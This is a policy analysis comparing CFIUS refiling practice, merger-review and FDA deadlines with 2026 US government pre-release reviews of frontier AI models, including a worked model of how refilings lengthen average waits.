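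Escalation works when a junior official is holding up a case, or when two agencies disagree and need someone with authority to decide. It is less useful when senior officials are causing the delay, as they sometimes appear to be. Covington found that some agencies were requiring their leadership to approve every transaction in their field. By August, it also reported that senior officials at certain agencies had become more willing to challenge their staff's recommendations, which sometimes led to late questions or to requests that companies refile deals that had seemed close to approval. Escalating more cases could lead to more of these late questions and refilings.

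The staff have also become fewer and less experienced. Covington describes heavy turnover among career officials, and those who remain also run newer programs, such as controls on American investment abroad and on transfers of sensitive data. It says one result is less developed mitigation proposals, which take longer to negotiate. A faster internal timetable doesn't solve that problem and may make it worse if the first draft of an agreement arrives sooner but needs more revision.

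Visits to check companies' compliance fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, a sign of strain. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the lapses in funding and notes that CFIUS reports continued hiring for compliance and enforcement. Covington thinks the loss of personnel, the newer programs and early limits on travel and spending matter more. If Kirkland & Ellis is right, the agencies should recover once funding is stable, and the shot clock will be more likely to work.

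The delay could also move to the draft stage, before CFIUS accepts a notice. Mitchell and Dumbacher expected that after the long funding lapse CFIUS might start the riskiest cases first and send extra comments on the drafts of others. Officials would have another reason to send extra comments if the internal shot clock measured only accepted notices. Whether it also counts drafts isn't public.

### American merger review

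Competition law gives a closer look at what happens when a government limits refiling. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR), companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and then usually wait 30 days before closing. If the agency handling the case wants to investigate further, it issues a "second request", a demand for documents and data. The companies then cannot close until 30 days after they have substantially complied.

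A buyer that wants to avoid a second request can give the agency more time by withdrawing its filing and submitting it again, which starts another 30 days. Under 16 C.F.R. 803.12(c), the buyer can do this once without a new fee if it refiles within two business days and the deal has not changed materially. A buyer that wants a third period has to pay again, and the fee for the largest deals is more than $2 million.

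Refiling a merger notice with the antitrust agencies resembles refiling at CFIUS, with two differences. The short limit for refiling rules out the months-long gaps that GAO found in CFIUS cases before 2007. Only one free restart is allowed, so the reviewing agency has to decide after about 60 days whether the case needs a full investigation. The antitrust agencies issue second requests in about 2 or 3 percent of reported deals in most years, while CFIUS investigates more than half of its notices.

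The delay in difficult cases comes after the second request. The companies may need months to comply, and the second 30-day waiting period starts only when they have finished. The agencies then commonly ask them to sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal for longer than the law requires. This extra time is contractual, so it does not appear as an extension of the statutory deadline. In the early 2020s, significant American merger investigations lasted an average of roughly 11 to 12 months from the deal's announcement, according to Dechert's regular survey. The two 30-day waiting periods account for about two of those months.

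The Justice Department changed its terms on July 23, 2026, when it published a new model timing agreement and returned to what it calls targeted second requests. It now asks companies to wait 60 days after full compliance, down from 90 in its 2022 model, according to Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request*. That shortens the wait from three times the statutory period to twice.

Companies that choose the new track start by handing over the documents most likely to settle the case. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Antitrust Division Institutionalizes Quick Escalation to Front Office*, they then get a meeting with the Antitrust Division's leadership within 21 days. Within another 14 days, the division must close the case, change what it is asking for, or require full compliance. Named senior officials therefore decide at most 35 days after the first documents arrive, which is far more specific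 than anything known about the CFIUS shot clock.

The new track may not save time. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* points out that the department may still demand full compliance, and that the agreement commits the companies to a long wait afterward. A deal that goes through both stages could take longer than one that went straight to full compliance. The model also does not bind the FTC, as Davis Polk's *DOJ Revives Expedited Merger Review Process* notes, so a company's timetable depends partly on which agency takes its case.

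### Merger review in the European Union

The European Commission has stricter limits after notification and a longer wait before it. A first-phase review lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer remedies. An in-depth review lasts 90 working days. Remedies offered late add 15, and the companies can request or agree to up to 20 more. At their longest, the two phases total 160 working days, a little under eight months.

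These deadlines start only when the companies submit a complete notification. Before that, the companies discuss drafts with the Commission's staff, much as they do with CFIUS, and the law sets no limit on how long this takes. The Commission suggests making contact at least two weeks before filing, but in complicated cases the talks often last many months.

If companies fail to answer an information request on time, the Commission can also issue a formal decision demanding the answer and suspend the deadline until it receives one. Some of the outside experts GAO interviewed in 2018 wanted a similar pause at CFIUS. An advantage of a pause is that the case keeps its number and history, and anyone can see that the deadline has moved. The drawback is that the authority chooses what to ask for and can make a suspension more likely by sending a broad request with a short time limit, although the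 law allows a suspension only when the companies are responsible for the missing information.

In Bayer's takeover of Monsanto, the published deadlines covered less than half of the time between announcement and approval. The companies announced the deal in September 2016 and formally notified the Commission more than nine months later, on June 30, 2017. The Commission approved it with conditions on March 21, 2018, just under nine months after the notification. Bayer needed some of the time before notification to prepare its filing and plan which businesses to sell, so not all of that period was consultation.

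In-depth European reviews have averaged roughly a year and a half from announcement, according to Dechert's survey, about twice the maximum that the Merger Regulation appears to allow. Companies can refile in Europe too, but they and the Commission have less need for it because the talks at the start are open-ended and reviews can be suspended later.

### Drug review and decisions made at the deadline

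The tight deadlines discussed so far have caused delay elsewhere. Research on the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suggests that tight deadlines may also lead to worse decisions.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees toward the cost of reviewing their products, and in return the FDA commits to timetables. It now aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of priority applications within 6 months. For most new drugs, these periods begin after a 60-day check that the application is complete. If a company submits a major amendment during the review, such as a large new set of data, the FDA can extend the goal date by three months, but only once per review cycle.

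The FDA can meet its goal without approving a drug, because a letter listing the application's deficiencies counts as action. The company can then resubmit, which starts a new cycle of two or six months depending on how much new material there is. Resubmission is the nearest equivalent to a refiled CFIUS notice, and it creates the same statistical problem, because the agency can meet every goal on a drug that takes three cycles. Unlike a company refiling with CFIUS, the drug company receives a written explanation of what is wrong before the new period begins.

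GAO reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The fees had paid for many more reviewers over the same years, so the deadlines explain only part of the drop. CFIUS, by contrast, has been given its shot clock while experienced staff are leaving.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after the 1992 law, FDA drug approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new warning of the most serious kind.

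These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could be small or very large. FDA officials also disputed the data in a letter to the journal. A larger study by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Its evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cause these problems by cutting into the discussion that normally takes place late in a review.

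The findings are good evidence that deadlines change when officials decide, and reasonable but weaker evidence that they make some decisions worse. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they could tend both to reach the deadline and to cause trouble later, even if nobody rushed. The comparison cannot fully rule this out, since regulators do not assign drugs to approval dates at random. But difficulty alone does not explain why approvals began to bunch at the new deadlines after 1992, and the comparison drugs include those that took even longer to review.

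CFIUS decisions also cluster at the deadline, but nobody outside the government can check whether those decisions turn out worse, because the cases are confidential and a security failure may never become public. If the FDA findings apply to CFIUS, they support letting some cases take longer, and the best argument for refiling is that officials don't have to rush to either clear or prohibit a deal.

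### Who loses when time runs out

The four systems differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. An American merger can go ahead when the waiting period ends, unless the agency gets a court to stop it. In Europe, a deal is automatically approved if the Commission misses its deadline. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, however late the agency is. CFIUS is closer to the FDA, because companies get no safe harbor if it doesn't act, and an undecided case can go to the President.

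When American merger agencies want more time, they have to ask the companies for a timing agreement and offer something in return, such as an early meeting with senior officials or a narrower demand for documents. Otherwise the companies could comply with the demand, wait 30 days and close the deal. A company under CFIUS review has little to bargain with because it needs the extra time at least as much as the agencies do. The agencies can therefore get more time without promising an earlier decision or even a written list of their remaining concerns.

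Limiting each deal to one refiling, as in merger review, would affect only the longest CFIUS cases. It would have forced a decision on U.S. Steel by September 23, 2024, three months before the Committee gave up trying to agree. But agencies that knew they had only two notices could spend longer on the draft, as the European Commission does. A limit on refiling would therefore need a limit on the whole draft stage too. Otherwise, companies might wait just as long even if the annual report showed a shorter process.

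## Government review periods for AI models in 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to wait for a government review before releasing a model. The closest equivalent to the CFIUS timetable was a voluntary 30-day period in a presidential order. But that summer, OpenAI limited a major release at the government's request, with no fixed end date. Several bills in Congress would give the government legal power over releases.

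### The order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private after weeks of conflict inside the White House over how strictly to regulate AI. He had called off a planned signing on May 21, and The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the final version as much narrower than the draft he rejected then. The final order allows the government up to 30 days with a model. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, as long as a CFIUS review and investigation combined.

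The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose hacking and other cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order gave the NSA, the government's cybersecurity agency and the Treasury 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can do the following:

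1. ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies
2. give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
3. choose those partners together with the government, so that they can use the model early to protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days in the second step end when the partners get the model, and the public may get it much later, though news reports often described the step as a 30-day review before launch. The order sets no length for the partner stage. It also doesn't limit how long the NSA may take to decide whether a model qualifies, so time can pass before the 30 days as well as after them.

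Suppose a developer plans to give a model to partners on March 31, 2027. Government access could start on March 1. If the partners then test the model for four weeks, the public gets it on April 28, which is 58 days after the government did.

The developer starts this period by handing over the model, whereas CFIUS starts its own review period by accepting a notice. The period also depends on a release date that the developer picks and can change. The order has no rule on extensions, so if the developer in the example delayed the partner release by two weeks, it's unclear whether the government would keep its access for 44 days or have to give it up after 30.

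Formally, the developer can release its model when the review period ends. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* notes that the order gives the government no veto and lets developers decide when to release a model. The order also rules out using its framework to create a mandatory license. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but when the review period ends, the order works more like American merger review than drug approval.

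A developer cannot enforce the 30-day limit because the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The order also makes the work subject to available funding but does not pause the 30 days during a lapse in appropriations. If a lapse stopped the testing, the developer could in principle still release the model on its planned date, while a company under CFIUS review would have to wait.

### The unpublished framework

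The agencies finished the framework at about the time the order required. In early August an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and on August 4 White House staff went over it with AI companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those companies.

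The White House did not plan to publish the framework, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Only participating companies would learn the details. These companies had proposed edits to a draft, but they got no copy of the final text and could not scan or photograph it at the August meeting, so they were largely relying on memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September. The sources also said that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. On September 10, CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework.

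Outsiders therefore could not check whether the framework kept the 30-day limit, allowed extensions or set a length for the partner stage. The CFIUS deadlines are in the U.S. Code, so a company's lawyers can cite them when an official runs late. A developer that was only told a deadline in a meeting is in a much weaker position.

The government has good reason to classify the tests, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. It could still publish how long a review lasts and what happens at the end without revealing anything about the tests.

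The Next Web argues that secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day window together work as a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge, even though the order calls the review voluntary. WilmerHale's reading is right about the text of the order. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can hardly tell whether its model qualifies, so it has to ask the government. The release of GPT-5.6 also supports The Next Web's view, because the government had much more control over it than the order describes.

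### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models, in stages in June and July 2026, before the August framework existed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around late May | OpenAI begins previewing GPT-5.6 with the government |
| June 2 | Trump signs the order |
| June 24 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discusses the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and tells staff that the release will be limited |
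| June 25 | News of the government's request becomes public |
| June 26 | About 20 companies get access |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases the models to the general public |
| August 4 | The White House goes over the finished framework with companies |

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, which meant that any one agency could hold up the rest, as at CFIUS.

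A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Shortly before, the Commerce Department had issued a directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes the directive as an export control order prompted by concern about the models' hacking abilities. The request to OpenAI was voluntary, but it came soon after the government had used compulsory powers against OpenAI's main competitor.

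OpenAI accepted the limits because it considered them the best way to make the models widely available within weeks. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its statement on the day of the limited release, the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI and Altman described the government's role differently. OpenAI's statement refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that the company had only sent officials a list. But Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as quoted in The Information's *Salesforce Employees Worry Over Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack*. The memo is probably more accurate, since Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under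 restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved the companies. According to Axios, OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Quartz (2026), Altman said officials raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, and that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were involved. OpenAI released the models to everyone after the administration approved the release. At the time, Altman was also discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI with the administration, which gave the company another reason to stay on good terms with officials.

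The limited release lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for in his memo. The government had been previewing the models for about a month before that, so the whole process took roughly six weeks. This loosely resembles the sequence in the June order, with about 30 days for the government, then a partner stage, then the public. The resemblance is only loose because officials may have seen demonstrations during that month without full access to test the models.

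The biggest difference from the order came at the end, when OpenAI waited for approval. The order lets the developer release a model when it is ready. Nobody had set a period for the limited release, so OpenAI had no deadline to hold the government to. Officials had told OpenAI that they supported a wider launch soon if the extra testing raised no concerns, but that left the timing to the officials.

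OpenAI attributed the phased release partly to its own uncertainty, so the government was not the only reason for the 13 days. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the most powerful of the three models found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its threshold for critical cyber risk, but wrote that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model. It planned to use the preview to see whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work too often. OpenAI might therefore have released the models in stages anyway, though probably to partners of its own choosing.

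### What the administration's current practice is

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) says that one of the bills in Congress would require approval before a release, which would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The paper does not describe that approach, and the June order explicitly avoids requiring approval. The evidence for an approval system comes mostly from how officials acted in June and July.

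Government testing before release was already common by then, but release did not depend on government approval. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had voluntarily submitted models to CAISI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

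With GPT-5.6, officials went further and decided who could use the model and when everyone else could get it. They exercised the same control over two Anthropic models after release. By July 9, Anthropic had been able to make Fable 5 generally available again, but only a small group of American organizations could use Mythos 5. On July 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

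In practice, approval in the summer of 2026 meant that officials examined the most capable models, chose or cleared the first users, and told the developer when it could release a model more widely. They did this through requests, backed by the possibility of an export control order. These cases all came before the August framework was final, so they can't show whether officials later kept to the order's voluntary terms. The 13 days for GPT-5.6 are also poor evidence of a typical review period, because they come from a single case in which both sides wanted a quick release.

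### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding". The accord's text leaves open whether these steps could later become law.

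SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. None of the dated commitments that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* requires a company to hold back a model. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If a company chose to wait for its auditor before releasing a model, the accord would not limit the wait.

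### Bills in Congress

A bill by Senator Mark Warner would have required developers to give the government access to a model at least 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it on September 29, the day of the accord. The limit for a CFIUS review is also 45 days, but Warner's bill set a minimum, so a developer could have given access three months before release and still complied.

The three main bills still under discussion in early December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues compare what the bills require but do not give a review period in days for any of them.

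| Bill | Main sponsor | Who evaluates models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Rep. Don Beyer and others | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with a power to block release |

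Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would formalize current practice. Under the act, a developer would have to wait for a late decision, as a drug company does, unless the law treated silence as approval. But a license required by law could come with a deadline and a right of appeal, and OpenAI had neither in June. Those details would mostly determine whether developers were better off than under informal requests.

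A power to block a release works more like merger review. The FRONTIER Act relies on that power without setting safety standards of its own. The SAFE AI Act combines it with standards that models must meet, so a developer could be delayed while trying to meet them even if the government never blocked a release.

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would work inside the companies and test a model before the developer deployed it, even for internal use. They could presumably begin while the developer was still finishing the model, which could shorten the wait between completion and release without reducing the total time spent on the review. CFIUS agencies similarly do some of their work on draft notices. Starting early would also make it harder to say what day a review began.

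Most of the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would not face most of its rules until July 2028, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. By the time evaluators started work, the models could be quite different from the ones Congress had in mind.

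### Delays that no government review requires

A release can also come late because the developer wants more time. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay, more than three times as long as the limited release of GPT-5.6. By the company's account, the delay was its own decision and no official had to end it. Anthropic had also limited a release in April, sharing Mythos with selected partners instead of the public. That was probably its own choice too, since Axios described the government's June request to OpenAI as the first of its kind.

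A delay counts as a release hold only if the company is waiting for a government examination, so it matters who chose the delay. The public announcement may not make this clear, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with officials could describe a delay they requested as voluntary. Similarly, a request to refile with CFIUS formally comes from the company, whoever first suggested it. OpenAI's delay was easier to classify because the company said openly in June that the government had asked for it.

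When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the September accord, he said that how to address the risks of AI was "still under discussion". In November he suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would limit a company's use of its own model in research, and could apply even if the model was already on sale. An ordinary release hold would delay customers' access but let the developer use the model internally from the start.

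Outsiders would find Amodei's wait harder to check than a hold on public releases, because only people inside a company can see when its researchers start using a model to build its successor. The rule would therefore need inspectors with access to the company, such as the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act. It would also need a definition of "much stronger" that a developer could apply before it knew everything the model could do.

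## Would a fixed hold on AI releases be lengthened by consent?

Developers would probably agree to extend a fixed hold if they needed the government's approval to release a model. They would do so less often if they could release the model once the hold expired, though officials with other powers over the company could still ask for more time, as they did with GPT-5.6. AI reviews have no record like the CFIUS annual reports, so for now this answer is based on comparing the two kinds of review.

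### The argument from CFIUS

Four conditions make refiling common at CFIUS:

1. Some problems come to light only near the deadline.
2. At the deadline, the agency can impose something worse than delay.
3. The company values approval and the agency's goodwill more than speed.
4. The company can restart its filing at little cost.

If all four are true of AI releases too, developers will often agree to wait past a fixed deadline. The power to impose something worse matters most, because a company that can go ahead on the last day has little reason to agree to more time.

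### Problems that surface late

Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 is an example of a problem found late. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company found its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Developers can test safeguards properly only when a model is nearly finished, so defects will tend to appear close to the planned release.

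Other problems appear after release. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public launch, after reports that people could bypass its guardrails. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found the method, and Amazon's chief executive passed it on to the Treasury Secretary. Officials who remember this may want more time than any fixed hold allows, although no hold would be long enough to find every flaw.

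The government could also run late for lack of staff. According to Rasser, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Two large models arriving in the same month could overload an office of that size. But CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and can compare a new model with its predecessors, while CFIUS often knows nothing about a buyer until the buyer files.

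### What officials could do at the deadline

CFIUS can send an unresolved case to the President. The June executive order on AI contains no such step, but Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the order does not specify what happens to developers who decline to take part. That leaves agencies room to create their own incentives.

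The government soon showed how severe these could be. On June 12, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic concluded it had to shut the model down for everyone, and public access returned after 18 days. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this use of export controls an implicit threat to all future frontier models.

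The threat may be legally weak. Rasser notes that it is unsettled whether export rules cover a foreigner's use of a model that runs on American servers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorized the order. But a developer with a launch days away cannot wait for a court ruling, and OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 that week.

A new law could give officials much less to threaten developers with. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act, as King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* describes it, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, compared with 45 days in the Warner proposal that opponents blocked in September. Developers would not need approval or have to add safeguards. To extend the hold past 21 days, officials would have to persuade the developer or rely on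 some other law.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would have nearly the opposite effect. One of its options would let an agency seek to stop a company from deploying further models if an independent evaluator had too little time or access to do the job well. A developer that insisted on its original date could therefore commit a violation, which gives it a strong reason to agree to more time. The framework's possible safeguards include requiring the agency to go to court and letting it act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk.

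Approval is also worth less to a developer than to a foreign buyer. CFIUS clearance gives the buyer a safe harbor from later review, but Fable 5 was already on sale when the government intervened, and Anthropic's framework would give developers no immunity for complying. Officials who can act after release have less need to settle everything beforehand. The exception is when a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, because nobody can recall them.

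### Rivals, speed and goodwill

Delay hurts AI developers because rivals catch up quickly. GPT-5.6, which officials considered about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, reached its first customers two to three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. A 45-day hold followed by one refiling would take 90 days, enough to erase a lead of that length. Some industry officials wanted the 90 days in the May draft of the executive order cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

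If all American developers faced the same hold, they would lose less ground to each other, but foreign developers would still gain on them. Arnold & Porter reports that the President pulled the May draft over concerns that it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese models. CFIUS agencies lose little by waiting, but officials who hold back an American model risk being blamed for helping China.

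However, the need for officials' goodwill would give developers a reason to consent to a longer hold. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so each will deal with the same few officials repeatedly. A foreign buyer making a single purchase can risk annoying CFIUS, but a developer that insists on its deadline in March may need those officials' help in June. The government is also a large customer and can punish a company in other ways. In March 2026, after Anthropic tried to restrict some uses of its models, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, as Rasser recounts.

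Repeated dealings restrain officials as well. If reviews regularly ran late, developers could stop volunteering for them, or lobby together for a stricter limit.

A completed review may help sales. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Lisa Falzone of Athena Security said it could become "a meaningful trust signal in procurement". That advantage shrinks if a rival signs up the customer first. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive also quoted in the article, expects large developers to absorb review periods more easily than small ones.

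OpenAI prioritized goodwill when it released GPT-5.6. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news" but accepted it. However, that delay lasted 13 days, and accepting it does not show that OpenAI would have agreed to another 45.

### Restarts and revised models

A company that refiles with CFIUS usually submits much the same deal, but an AI developer would often have a real reason to file again, because fixing a problem changes the model. If the rules treated every revised model as new, each fix during the hold would start another 45 days. A developer might then put off fixing small defects until after release, which would make the released model less safe.

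OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, which Khan annotates line by line, addresses part of this problem by calling for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation. Such thresholds are hard to set. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that fine-tuning and other late training steps can change what a model can do while using little computing power. A threshold based on computing power would miss those changes. One based on abilities would catch more of them, but officials would have to test each new version to find out whether it had crossed the threshold.

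Under the June order, a restart would not require a form, because the developer can move its planned release date. A developer can also drop a version that has run into trouble and submit the next one. A count of filings would then show one abandoned model and one quick approval, even though customers had waited through both reviews.

### Limited release as a middle course

A buyer usually either owns a business or does not, although a mitigation agreement can keep it away from sensitive parts of the business. AI developers have more options between full release and no release. According to TechTarget, Anthropic extended its restricted Mythos preview on June 2 to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries while keeping it from the general public. Later in the year, Anthropic restricted its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

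Rasser proposes matching the remedy to the risk. A narrow flaw in the guardrails might need only a patch and monitoring. A model that gave moderate help to attackers could go to fewer users, with more logging. Emergency orders would be for acute threats. With such options, officials who still had doubts on day 45 could allow a limited release instead of asking for a refiling.

A limited release can last a long time because both sides can tolerate it. The developer earns some money and learns how people use the model, and officials contain most of the risk. Excluded customers bear much of the burden, and nobody asks for their consent. De Mooy put the number of organizations with approved access at roughly 100 in August, with no published criteria for joining them. If the official clock stopped when the first partner got access, as it does under the June order, the figures would not include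 the public's wait.

### Early access to unfinished models

The June order lets developers approach the government about models still under development, so consultation could begin weeks before any formal period. As with CFIUS drafts, the developer might give officials an early version, and they would test it and send questions while the developer kept training the model and adding safeguards. The developer would then submit the final version, and officials would decide whether the submission was complete and repeat some of the tests.

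Rasser expects a 30-day review to run largely alongside the developer's own testing and to add little delay. That is plausible for tests of raw ability, since testers can learn roughly what a model can do from an early version, but less so for tests of safeguards, which developers tend to finish last. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI evaluate the safeguards as well as the model, and CAISI could not finish that evaluation on a version without them.

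Disputes over whether a submission is complete are likely if nobody has written down what a developer must include. In late June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that even the administration did not know what standards a company had to meet before a broad release. Anthropic's more specific framework would give evaluators the unredacted risk report and system cards (documents on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards), access to the most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Anyone can check whether the documents have arrived, but evaluators can keep asking new questions.

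Anthropic has gone further and given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what Johnson quotes as "employee-like access." Evaluators who are there all along should need less time at the end. But if the government adopted this arrangement, it would be hard to say which day a review began.

### A worked example

Suppose each model goes through 14 days of consultation and then a 45-day hold that always runs in full. At the end of each hold, the developer has a 25 percent chance of refiling, which immediately starts another 45-day hold without another consultation.

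Write c for the days of consultation, h for the length of the hold and r for the chance of refiling. Every model has one filing, a share r has a second, a share r² has a third, and so on. The average number of filings is therefore 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r), and the average wait is:

c + h/(1 − r) = 14 + 45/0.75 = 74 days

| Number of filings | Share of models | Days from first contact to release |
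|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 59 |
| 2 | 19% | 104 |
| 3 | 5% | 149 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 194 or more |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. One model in four waits at least 104 days. If consultation began on March 1, 2027, a developer that never refiled could release its model on April 29, and one that refiled once would wait until June 13. Officials could still report that every hold ended on time, after exactly 45 days.

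Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters:

| Change to the example | Average wait in days | Longest possible wait in days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | No limit |
| No refilings | 59 | 59 |
| 10 percent chance of refiling | 64 | No limit |
| 50 percent chance of refiling | 104 | No limit |
| At most one refiling per model | 70 | 104 |
| 28 days of consultation | 88 | No limit |
| A single 15-day extension replaces refiling | 63 | 74 |

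Two more weeks of consultation would add 14 days to every model's wait. Refiling adds 15 days on average, but all of that delay falls on a quarter of the models. A law that dealt only with refiling could therefore leave about as much delay in place as it prevented.

The 25 percent is the CFIUS refiling rate for 2025, used here as an assumption, not a forecast. The rate was only 11 percent in 2020, and much of the refiling in 2025 involved Chinese buyers, who have no obvious counterpart among American AI developers. CFIUS refilings also usually follow an investigation, often close to day 90, and depend on the threat of a referral. A hold on AI releases would probably have a lower refiling rate if it ended in automatic release, but could have a higher one if it required approval and treated each revised model as new.

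The example also gives every filing the same chance of another refiling, however many came before. In practice, a second hold might resolve the problem, or a model that had failed once might be more likely to fail again. Even with real data, estimating the rate would take years, because there are so few frontier models. If the true rate were 25 percent and the government reviewed eight models in a year, there would be a one in ten chance that no developer refiled.

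### Release or a longer hold at expiry

Proposals published in 2026 differ most on what should happen when time runs out.

| Proposal | Time allowed | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | A period set by statute, with no number given | The developer may release without penalty |
| Khan | As in the blueprint | A time-limited extension |
| De Mooy | A maximum period | Release, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and explains why |
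| Rasser | 30 days before release | Restrictions lapse |
| Secure AI Act | At least 21 days of access | The developer may release |

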